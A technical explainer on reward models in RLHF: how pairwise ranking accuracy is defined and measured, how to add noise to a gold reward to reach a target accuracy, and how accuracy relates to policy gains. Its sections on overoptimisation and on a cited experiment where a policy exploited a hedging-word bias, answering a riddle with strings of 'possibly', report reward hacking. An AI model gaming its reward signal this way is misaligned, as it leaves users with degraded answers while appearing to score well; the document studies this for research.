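# Building reward models to a chosen pairwise ranking accuracy, and what that accuracy does for the trained policy

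## What pairwise ranking accuracy measures and why one would set it

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one, so RLHF starts from a large collection of these picks. It fits a reward model to them, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The literature calls this language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

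Pairwise ranking accuracy ("accuracy" for short) is the usual measure of a reward model's quality. It is the percentage of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer already judged better. Random guessing gets 50%. A builder can also choose a target accuracy first, say 75%, and then try to make a reward model that hits it.

### From preference labels to scores

One training example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ that the annotator chose and the answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. The label gives only a direction, with no indication of how much better the chosen answer is. Getting scores out of it requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. Under this model the probability of choosing one answer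 over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training then looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, this amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

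$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair with equal scores contributes a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Each training step therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down, and pushes hardest on pairs the model scores in the wrong order. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Builders usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

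Some labels are ties. For these, *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method from Nakano and colleagues that averages the log-probabilities of the two possible orders, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that every answer has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different curve relating the utility gap to the probability of choosing the better answer. Under the logistic assumption, annotators choose the worse answer 12% of the time when the true utility gap is 2. Such errors limit the accuracy anyone can measure against noisy labels.

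### How the scores steer a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change.

Policy gradient methods change the policy by sampling answers, scoring them, and raising the probability of those with above-average reward while lowering the rest. In RLOO, the average for each answer is the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last is 4 above the mean of the others and the first is 2.67 below, so the update strongly raises the probability of the last and lowers that of the first. PPO and GRPO, the other common versions, differ mainly in how they estimate the average and how they limit the size of an update. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which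 measures how far the policy has moved from where it started.

The true reward is what the builder cares about, and the proxy reward is the reward model's imperfect approximation of it, which the policy is trained to maximise. Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

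### The definition, and three choices inside it

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a formal definition. For a prompt $x$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of answers, a reward model $r$ and a true reward $r^*$,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

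Accuracy on a prompt is the share of pairs that the two rewards put in the same order, and accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean over the set. The result depends on the prompts, on $\mathcal{D}$, and on how ties are treated, so a target accuracy must specify all three to be well defined.

The choice of pairs can matter enormously. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and there are three sensible answers and one about French vineyards:

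| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2.0 |
| B | 8 | 2.4 |
| C | 7 | 1.1 |
| D (vineyards) | 1 | −3.0 |

Four answers make six pairs, and the reward model ranks only A and B in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. On the same prompt, its accuracy depends on which pairs are counted: it is 100% on the three easy pairs, those involving D, and 67% on the three close pairs among A, B and C.

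A reward model's accuracy also varies between real test sets. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, ran ten reward models on several cleaned test sets from HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The best model, Starling-34B, got 80.5% on one helpfulness set and 74.0% on another. On the same two sets, Beaver-7B got 25.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 65.7%, clearly above it. To clean the sets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair four times and removed the pairs on which its judgments split two to two. Those are presumably the close pairs, so the cleaned sets are probably easier than the originals.

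The pairs on which to measure accuracy depend on how the reward model will be used. During policy gradient training, it scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts (on-policy answers). Benchmarks mostly contain off-policy pairs, whose answers come from other sources. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can therefore mislead (one of their reward models had 76% accuracy off-policy and 59% on-policy). For best-of-n, the relevant prompts are the ones users will send.

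Ties usually matter little when scores are continuous, but they are common when a reward model gives whole-number grades. Under the formula above, a tied score counts as correct only if the true rewards also tie. Liu and colleagues and *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, instead require the chosen answer to score strictly higher, so a tie is an error. Under that rule, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has an accuracy of 0%, though it is exactly as informative as a coin flip. Accuracies reported for models with whole-number grades should therefore state how ties are counted.

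Other measures have similar names but are stricter, so their scores should not be listed in the same column as pairwise accuracies. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy next to "best-of-N accuracy", which requires the preferred answer to outscore every alternative. *Cheems* also reports the share of prompts on which every pair is ordered correctly. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. A model that scores 75% there could have a pairwise accuracy, measured between the correct answer and each wrong one, anywhere from 75% to 92%, because each failed prompt may involve one, two or three misordered pairs.

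The wine example shows why the stricter measures exist. Best-of-4 with that reward model returns B instead of A and loses one point of true reward. If the reward model had swapped B and C instead, its accuracy would still be 83%, but best-of-4 would return A and lose nothing.

### Only the order counts

Pairwise ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each score difference. Doubling every score or adding 10 to each therefore leaves accuracy unchanged. The same is true of any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt.

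This rules out a tempting shortcut. Reward models are often overconfident, and the standard repair is to divide all scores by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that predictions of 88% come true about 88% of the time. With a temperature of 4, a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 0.5 and the predicted probability drops from 88% to 62%. The loss changes and the calibration changes, but the answer that was ahead is still ahead. No temperature will turn an 80% reward model into a 75% one. To move accuracy, a builder has to change the ranking of at least some pairs. (Rounding or clipping the scores can also move it, because this merges different scores into ties, and then the tie rule decides.)

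Sun and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to match the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, and that the Bradley-Terry model is just one way to achieve this. They offer an ordinary binary classifier as an alternative. Their argument holds for best-of-n, because any increasing transformation leaves the top answer unchanged.

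In policy gradient, by contrast, the size of each update depends on the actual scores. Razin and colleagues built a reward model by squeezing the scores of their true reward closer together without reordering them. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to give, fell from 0.256 to 0.111. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy, even 100%, and still give a policy very different training signals.

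### Two reasons for choosing a number

One reason to set a reward model's accuracy is to study how it affects the final policy, which requires reward models that differ in accuracy and in as little else as possible. Public reward models are unsuitable because they also differ in size and training data. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten of their own. All ten started from the same Llama-3-instruct-8B model, but each was trained with a different share of its labels reversed, called the flip rate. They set the flip rate and measured the resulting accuracy, rather than setting accuracy directly, as in most experiments of this kind.

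The other reason to set a pairwise accuracy is quality control. Liu and colleagues complain that alignment researchers routinely used off-the-shelf reward models without checking them, and their figures support this. GPT-J, which earlier work had used as a reward model, got 45% on the cleaned harmlessness set. They advise evaluating a reward model rigorously before using it for anything. Requiring a minimum accuracy on relevant pairs is the obvious way to do that.

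A developer who sets a minimum accuracy of 75% is happy with a reward model that reaches 80%, but an experimenter who wants exactly 75% has missed the target and may have to make the model worse on purpose. The experimenter also needs to measure accuracy much more precisely, and needs a ground truth to measure it against.

### A reward model in the place of people

Human preference is a poor measure for experiments because it is expensive to collect, noisy, and available only for answers that people have already read, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Experimenters therefore treat a strong reward model as the true reward, which papers call the "gold", "golden" or "ground truth" reward. This model can label any pair consistently and with little computation, and it can also score the final policy.

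Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth. They used it to relabel 80% of the training split of UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, then trained their own reward models on the relabelled data and kept the other 20% for optimising the policy. Wen and colleagues used each of their ten reward models in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs of ground truth and proxy from ten training runs.

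A stand-in is a neural network with its own quirks, and a proxy built from a similar network may share them, so the proxy probably agrees with the stand-in more easily than it would with people. This is most worrying for Wen and colleagues, whose stand-ins and proxies share a starting point and most of their training data, and some of whose stand-ins had themselves learned from partly reversed labels. Razin and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a different stand-in and got analogous results, which helps but doesn't settle whether human judgments would give them too.

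### How precisely accuracy can be measured

Every reported accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample of pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard formula for a proportion applies, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting with every evaluation. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: } p \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

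If a reward model scores 75% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.37 points and the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 73% or 77%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so getting it down to one point takes about 7,200 pairs. Labeling that many takes little compute with a stand-in true reward but is expensive with human annotators.

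The formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. For a benchmark category with 100 pairs, it gives a margin of error of 8.5 points at 75% accuracy, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on this kind of normal approximation below a few hundred data points.

Testing two reward models on the same pairs allows a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy. Suppose two models are each about 75% accurate on the same 1,000 pairs, and whether one ranks a pair correctly has a correlation of 0.5 with whether the other does. Treating the two results as separate samples gives the difference a margin of error of 3.8 points. Analyzing the pair-by-pair differences, as Miller advises, reduces that margin to 2.7 points.

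All of this assumes independent pairs, and preference data often breaks the assumption. Lambert describes how the builders of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, had annotators rank between 4 and 9 answers per prompt. That makes 6 to 36 pairs from a single prompt, and they are highly correlated. If a reward model misjudges one answer, it will tend to get several of that answer's pairs wrong together. The correction that Miller recommends is a clustered standard error, which allows for results from the same prompt moving together. If prompt $c$ supplies $m_c$ of the $n$ pairs and the reward model orders $k_c$ of them correctly, it comes to

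$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \big(k_c - p\,m_c\big)^2}$$

The bracket is the number of correct pairs on that prompt, over or under what the overall accuracy $p$ would predict.

In the worst case, all pairs from a prompt are ranked right or wrong together, so each prompt counts as one observation. A thousand pairs at six per prompt then count as only 167 observations, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy grows from 2.7 points to 6.6. Real data should fall between this case and full independence. Miller found that on three question-answering tests with grouped questions, the standard error that accounts for the grouping was 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times the one that ignores it. Those tests did not involve reward models, but a factor of 3 would mean that 7,200 pairs carry as much information as 800 independent ones.

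When there are many prompts, the easy solution is to take one pair from each. Wen and colleagues had 2,733 distinct prompts after removing duplicates from the first RewardBench. With one pair per prompt and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is 1.6 points.

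## Calculations: how much error to add to a known reward to reach a target accuracy

An experimenter who has a stand-in for the true reward can make a less accurate reward model without training, by adding a random error to each answer's true score and using the sum as the proxy reward. Small errors reverse the ranking only of answers with nearly equal scores, and larger errors reverse more rankings. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, an exact formula gives the accuracy for a given error size, or the error size needed for a target accuracy.

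### From noise to accuracy

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true reward and $t$ that of the errors. Both describe answers to a single prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share one. The errors are independent of the true reward and of each other:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, t^2)$$

Wen and colleagues analyse this model. For two random answers, the gap in true reward has variance $2s^2$ and the gap in errors has variance $2t^2$. The proxy misorders the pair when the error gap points the other way and is the larger of the two. Adding up over every size $x$ of the true gap gives

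$$\mathrm{acc} = 1 - \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{s\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/(4s^2)}\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}\,t}\right) dx$$

The first factor measures how common a gap of size $x$ is, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the chance that the errors overturn it. Wen and colleagues call the expression too complex to solve analytically and evaluate it numerically. (A line in the middle of their derivation drops a factor of 2, but the integral is right.)

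It does have a closed form, and a picture gets there faster than calculus. Divide the true gap by $\sqrt2 s$ and the error gap by $\sqrt2 t$, so that both become standard normal numbers, and plot them as one point in a plane. The distribution of such points looks the same in every direction, so the direction from the origin to the point is equally likely to be any angle. The misordered pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(t/s)$. The share of misordered pairs is the share of the full circle that the wedges take up, so

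$$\mathrm{acc} = 1 - \frac{\arctan(t/s)}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arctan(s/t)}{\pi}$$

When the errors have the same spread as the true reward, each wedge is 45° wide. The two wedges cover a quarter of the circle, so accuracy is 75%.

Statisticians have long known this result in terms of Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation $\rho$,

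$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

*The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) lists this formula for tau, *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces it to a 1909 work by Greiner, and *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves it using an angle whose cosine is $\rho$. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is $\rho = s/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, and substituting this into the formula gives the arctangent again.

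If $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is $\rho$, accuracy is $1 - \theta/180°$. Identical rewards are 0° apart, unrelated ones 90° apart (50% accuracy), and opposite ones 180° apart.

According to *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020), the formula for tau also holds for every other elliptical copula, including those of heavier-tailed relatives of the normal distribution. This extension is of limited use here, because a true reward and an independent error can be jointly elliptical only if both are normal.

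### From a target accuracy back to the noise

Solving for the noise gives

$$\frac{t}{s} = \tan\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

for a target accuracy $a$. The numbers in the table, and in the worked examples after it, are new arithmetic from the formulas and come from no paper.

| Target accuracy | Error size, $t/s$ | True gain, as a share of what the true reward would give | True gain, as a share of the proxy gain |
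|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.08 | 31% | 10% |
| 70% | 1.38 | 59% | 35% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.73 | 81% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.16 | 99% | 98% |

The last two columns describe best-of-n sampling. Take best-of-16 at 75% accuracy. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with the true reward itself gains $1.77s$. At 75% accuracy the errors are as large as $s$, which makes the spread of the proxy scores $\sqrt2 s$, and the winner's proxy score is on average $2.50s$ above the mean. Some of that is quality and some is luck. Wen and colleagues use a standard result for the split:

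$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\, r$$

When $t = s$, the fraction is one half, so the true gain is $1.25s$. This is 71% of $1.77s$, and the regret is $0.52s$.

The 71% is the correlation $\rho$, and it is the same for every n. Rescaling the proxy doesn't change it, but does change the one half. For example, multiplying every proxy score by 0.5 makes the proxy gain match the true gain on average and leaves accuracy at 75%. A gap between the two gains therefore means little unless both rewards are in the same units.

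Policy gradient leads to the same share in an idealised case. Suppose a policy can set the probability of each answer separately, and it maximises the proxy reward $r$ for a given KL divergence from its starting point. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, for some constant $\beta$, and rescales. With normal rewards and errors, this raises the mean true reward by $s^2/\beta$ and the mean error by $t^2/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $(s^2+t^2)/(2\beta^2)$. Optimising the true reward to the same KL divergence would raise its mean by $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}\,s/\beta$. Optimising the proxy therefore achieves a fraction $\rho$ of that gain, as before, or 71% at 75% accuracy.

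Increasing accuracy helps most when accuracy is low. Going from 60% to 70% raises the share of the gain that is retained by 28 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 14.

### Which spread to use

The formula requires the spread of true reward among the answers that will be paired. If the error stays the same size but the answers become more alike in true reward, accuracy falls. This may partly explain why a reward model from Razin and colleagues had 76% accuracy off-policy but 59% on-policy. If its errors were normally distributed and equally large on both kinds of answer, those figures would mean that on-policy answers differed in true reward only about a quarter as much as off-policy ones.

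The value of $s$ also varies between prompts, so noise set from a pooled estimate can miss the target accuracy. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest. Noise with $t = 1$ gives accuracies of 65% and 85%, which average to 75%. The pooled standard deviation is 1.46. Since the table gives $t/s = 1.00$ for 75%, a builder using the pooled value would set $t = 1.46$ and get an average accuracy of only 70%. A standard deviation over all scores in the dataset is worse because it also includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the ranking of two responses to the same prompt.

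Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, let the noise itself vary by prompt. In their model, true quality comes in whole-number levels, because people can only tell so many grades of answer apart. On prompt $x$, moving up one level adds $s_x$ to the score, and each answer also has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. (Here $s_x$ is the gap between two neighbouring levels and not a standard deviation.) For two answers one level apart, accuracy is

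$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_x}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_x}\right)$$

so 75% takes errors about 1.05 times the gap.

Reward models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy on individual prompts. If the ratio $s_x/\sigma_x$ is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, accuracy is 64% on the first half and 98% on the second, or 81% overall. A ratio of 1.24 on every prompt also gives 81%. A policy trained with the uneven reward model would get a clear signal on half of the prompts and a poor one on the rest, and the overall accuracy would not show the difference.

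When quality is a whole number, some noise has no effect on ranking. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that if every error is smaller than half a gap, answers of different quality never swap, since two such errors can't add up to a full gap. If a builder adds bounded noise, accuracy on these pairs therefore stays at 100% until the noise passes half a gap.

The other consequence is that pairs of equally good answers limit the accuracy a builder can reach by reducing the noise, because the definition that Razin and colleagues use counts any difference in score between such answers as a mistake. One of the prompts in Viswanathan and colleagues asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019, with six correct names and two wrong ones. That makes 28 pairs, and in 16 of them the two answers are equally good. A reward model that scores every correct name above every wrong one, but gives all eight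 different scores, has an accuracy of 12/28, or 43%. A builder aiming for 75% on these pairs could not reach it without removing the noise entirely. It makes more sense to leave tied pairs out of the target and measure them separately. Viswanathan and colleagues do this by measuring "discriminative ability" on pairs that differ in quality and "specificity" on pairs that don't.

### Three kinds of error at the same accuracy

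Independent noise is the simplest error to add, but there are others, and an experimenter can set each of them to 75%.

A bias tied to a feature rewards something other than quality. Take length: $r = r^* + bL$, where $L$ is the length of the answer in standard deviations from the prompt's average. If length has nothing to do with quality, $b$ simply takes the place of $t$, and $b = s$ gives 75%. If length and quality have a correlation of $c$, the correlation between proxy and true reward becomes

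$$\rho = \frac{s + bc}{\sqrt{s^2 + b^2 + 2bcs}}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the bonus has to rise to $2.73s$, because much of it goes to answers that deserve a high score anyway. With $c = -0.5$, a bonus of $0.73s$ is enough. If $c$ is above 0.71, no length bonus can bring accuracy down to 75%, because even ranking by length alone would be more accurate.

A blend mixes the true reward with a worse reward model. Suppose the worse model has 60% accuracy. In terms of angles, it lies 72° from the true reward, and the target of 75% lies at 45°. If both rewards have the same spread, and the true reward has weight 1, the weight that lands on an angle $\theta$ is

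$$k = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)}$$

Here the ratio of the worse model's weight to the better model's is $\sin 45°/\sin 27° = 1.56$, so the worse model supplies 61% of the total weight. As with length, the combined accuracy can't fall below the worse model's own accuracy.

If everything is jointly normal, all three proxies give the same average true gain under best-of-n. That gain depends only on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which is fixed by accuracy, so at 75% accuracy each proxy keeps 71% of the gain from selecting with the true reward. The selected answers still differ between proxies. If the error is a bias toward length, and length is unrelated to the true reward, the best-of-16 winner is on average 1.25 standard deviations longer than the mean answer.

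The kind of error matters when training a policy, because a policy can learn on some prompts that longer answers score higher and then write longer answers everywhere. It can't do that with independent noise, since the error on one answer carries no information about the error on the next. A blend falls in between, depending on how regular the worse model's mistakes are. It is probably the most realistic of the three, since its errors come from a trained model, but it gives the experimenter the least control over those errors.

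Viswanathan and colleagues show how a policy can exploit a feature. They trained reward models on mixtures of preference pairs. In each mixture, 80% or 90% of the pairs favoured the answer that followed the instructions, and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained against these reward models first got better at the task, then worse. With the 80% mixture, one policy eventually answered a riddle with a string of "possibly"s. The experiment compares ways of processing the scores, not kinds of error at equal accuracy, so it doesn't show how much worse errors that favour hedging are than the same amount of independent noise.

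### Finding the amount by search

Real scores are rarely normal, so the table only supplies a first guess. A search on held-out pairs does the rest:

1. Set aside pairs of answers from the source that matters, one pair per prompt, and score them with the true reward.
2. Draw one error with a standard deviation of 1 for every answer, and keep these errors for the whole search. The proxy is the true score plus $t$ times the error.
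3. Start from $t = 0$, where accuracy is 100%, and from some large $t$ where accuracy is below the target.
4. Measure accuracy halfway between, and keep whichever half still contains the target. Repeat.
5. Measure the final proxy on fresh pairs, because the search has fitted $t$ to the old ones.

Starting from a range of 0 to $4s$, nine rounds narrow $t$ to within $0.008s$. Near 75%, a change of $0.01s$ moves accuracy by 0.16 points, far less than the 2.7-point margin of error on 1,000 pairs. Further rounds would therefore only fit sampling noise.

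The search works because accuracy can only fall as $t$ grows. A pair switches only if the errors favour the worse answer, and then only once, when $t$ passes the true gap divided by the error gap. For additive errors, including a length bias, a builder can therefore compute the switching point for every pair instead of searching, then choose the $t$ at which a quarter of all pairs have switched if the target is 75%. This takes a single pass and assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution. The step-by-step search is still useful when switching points can't be computed, such as when a builder adjusts the share of corrupted training labels.

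### Redrawn noise and flipped comparisons

One easy mistake when adding error is to draw new noise every time the proxy scores an answer. On held-out pairs, this gives the same 75% accuracy as fixed noise. It also behaves the same in best-of-n, because each answer is scored once and selection favors answers whose noise happened to be high.

Under policy gradient, noise that is redrawn each time an answer is scored averages out. Its mean is zero, so the average update is the same as under the true reward, though individual updates vary more. If an answer is sampled 16 times in training and $t = s$, its average error has a standard deviation of $s/4$, and ranking answers by their average scores is 92% accurate. With 100 samples per answer, the accuracy is 97%. A policy meant to train on a 75% accurate reward model would therefore train on something close to the true reward.

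Using the text of the prompt and answer as the seed for the random number generator gives the same answer the same error every time. This works when answers are short enough to recur. But a policy that writes long answers hardly ever writes the same one twice, so each answer still gets an error unrelated to the previous ones, and training averages these errors out in much the same way. The 71% for an idealised policy assumed that it could find individual answers whose error happened to be favourable, which a language model mostly can't do on prompts it hasn't seen. For the error to steer training, similar answers need to share it. Viswanathan and colleagues make this point about their own model, saying that the noise in a reward model is a learnable function of the prompt and answer, and that the normal distribution only describes how it varies over the answers a policy samples. With a length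 bias or a blend, similar answers share their error automatically.

The other mistake is to leave the scores alone and flip each comparison with a weighted coin. Flipping 25% of comparisons gives a comparator with exactly 75% accuracy, but usually no reward model could produce the same comparisons. If the true order of three answers is A, B, C and the coin flips only the comparison between A and C, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which no three scores can reproduce. The chance of a cycle among three answers is $0.75 \times 0.25$, or 19%. Sixteen answers contain 560 triples, so about 105 will be cyclic on average, and "the best of 16" no longer has a clear meaning. Counting how many of the other 15 answers each one beats does produce a score, but it averages away some of the flips and raises the accuracy to roughly 82% (with ties counting half).

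Coin flips also misorder different pairs than added noise does. With normal noise at 75% accuracy, the proxy misorders 36% of pairs whose true gap is $0.5s$, 24% of those with a gap of $s$, and under 2% of those with a gap of $3s$. Coin flips misorder 25% of pairs at every gap, including pairs where any reader would see the difference. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots and cars on artificial feedback. They added noise to the underlying reward so that the noise would be consistent across six types of feedback, and they note that, unlike random flips, this mainly affects pairs with similar rewards. Flipping labels before training a reward model is a different procedure, because the trained model still gives every answer a score.

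### When the errors depend on quality

All of these calculations assume that errors are equally large for good and bad answers, and this assumption matters more than the exact shape of the distribution. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that it orders the better half of the answers at random among themselves. A quarter of all pairs have both answers in that half, and it gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Best-of-16 then almost always returns a random answer from the better half, which gains $0.80s$ on average, 45% of what the true reward would gain. Normal noise at the same accuracy would keep 92%. If the model instead orders only the worse half at random, its accuracy is still 87.5%, but best-of-16 loses practically nothing.

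An accuracy of 87.5% is not enough to identify which of these reward models one has. Viswanathan and colleagues say that noise of constant size across quality levels is unlikely in practice, and Metz and colleagues call their additive normal noise a simple assumption that others should replace with measurements of real human feedback. Heavy-tailed errors can do even more damage, because the true gain from best-of-n may then shrink as n grows.

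When Wen and colleagues compared their trained reward models with the curve under best-of-n, some lay well off it. They suggest that kinds of error other than independent noise are responsible. Part of the mismatch may also come from units, because they normalised the scores before comparing gains. If that gave both rewards the same spread, the expected ratio of gains at 75% accuracy is 71%, whereas their formula gives 50%.

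## Calculations: how label disagreement limits measurable accuracy

Without a stand-in for the true reward, a builder has to measure accuracy against human labels, some of which are wrong. Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is marked wrong wherever an annotator picked the worse answer. A target of 90% can therefore be unreachable however the model is trained.

### The best possible score against single labels

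Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the better answer with a probability that depends only on the gap in true reward. Nobody can predict which annotators will slip on which pairs, so the best a reward model can do is to back the better answer every time. Its expected accuracy is then the average of the logistic function over the gaps:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(|r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')|\big)\Big]$$

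Take a test set with equal numbers of pairs at five gaps:

| Gap in true reward | Label favours the better answer | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |
| Average | 75% | 68% |

A perfect reward model scores 75% on these labels, so a target of 75% requires a perfect model and a target of 80% is impossible.

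If the true rewards for a prompt's responses are normally distributed, the ceiling on measurable accuracy is 72.5% when their standard deviation is 1, 77.8% when it is 1.41, and 84.3% when it is 2.24. These percentages come from Sun and colleagues, who list them by the variance of a single response's reward. Numerical integration shows that the listed variances are instead those of the difference between two responses' rewards, which is twice as large, so the standard deviations here are calculated from halved variances.

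Sun and colleagues also add a factor for the annotators' skill, which multiplies every gap. Doubling the skill raises the ceiling by the same amount as doubling the spread of the answers. They suggest widening the gaps by comparing answers to different prompts, and prove that this makes labels more accurate on average for a broad class of distributions. Such comparisons may help training, but a test set built from them would not measure how well the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, which is the ranking that matters for the policy.

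### Correcting for reversed labels

Suppose the reward model has accuracy $a$ against the truth, and a share $e$ of the test labels is reversed at random. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $a$ = 90% and $e$ = 25%, $m$ is 70%. An experimenter who wants 75% accuracy against the truth should aim for a measured 62.5% on the same labels. Solving for $a$ gives

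$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

The division magnifies any error in $m$. On 1,000 pairs, a measured 70% has a margin of error of 2.8 points. At a flip rate of 25%, it corrects to 90%, with a margin of 5.7 points. Errors in $e$ matter even more. A measured 70% corrects to 83% if the flip rate is 20%, and to 100% if it is 30%. At $e$ = 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

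A worse problem is that the formula assumes the reward model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, when both tend to make mistakes on close pairs. Across the five gaps above, 24.7% of labels are wrong on average. Suppose a reward model guesses on pairs with a gap of 0.2 and gets all the others right, so its true accuracy is 90%. It would score 70% on these labels if its errors were spread evenly, but it scores 74% because its guesses fall where the labels carry almost no information. The correction then estimates its true accuracy at 98%.

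In general, the measured accuracy exceeds the formula's value by twice the covariance between the model being right and the label being right. The correction is exact when an experimenter has deliberately reversed labels at random. With natural human errors, it will usually overstate the reward model's accuracy.

### How often people agree

The flip rate of human labels is unknown, but agreement between people is easy to measure, and researchers often treat it as the ceiling on measurable accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels.

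It is closer to a lower bound. If a share $p$ of people prefers the more popular answer in a pair, a model that always backs that answer matches a random person with probability $p$. Two random people match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never higher than $p$, because both of them can deviate and the model doesn't. In the table above, annotators agree with each other on 68% of pairs, while the perfect reward model agrees with them on 75%. If the overall agreement rate is $A$, the ceiling against single labels lies between

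$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For the research reports, the ceiling on measurable accuracy is between 71% and 83%. It is at the top of this range if people disagree to the same degree on every pair, and at the bottom if they are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

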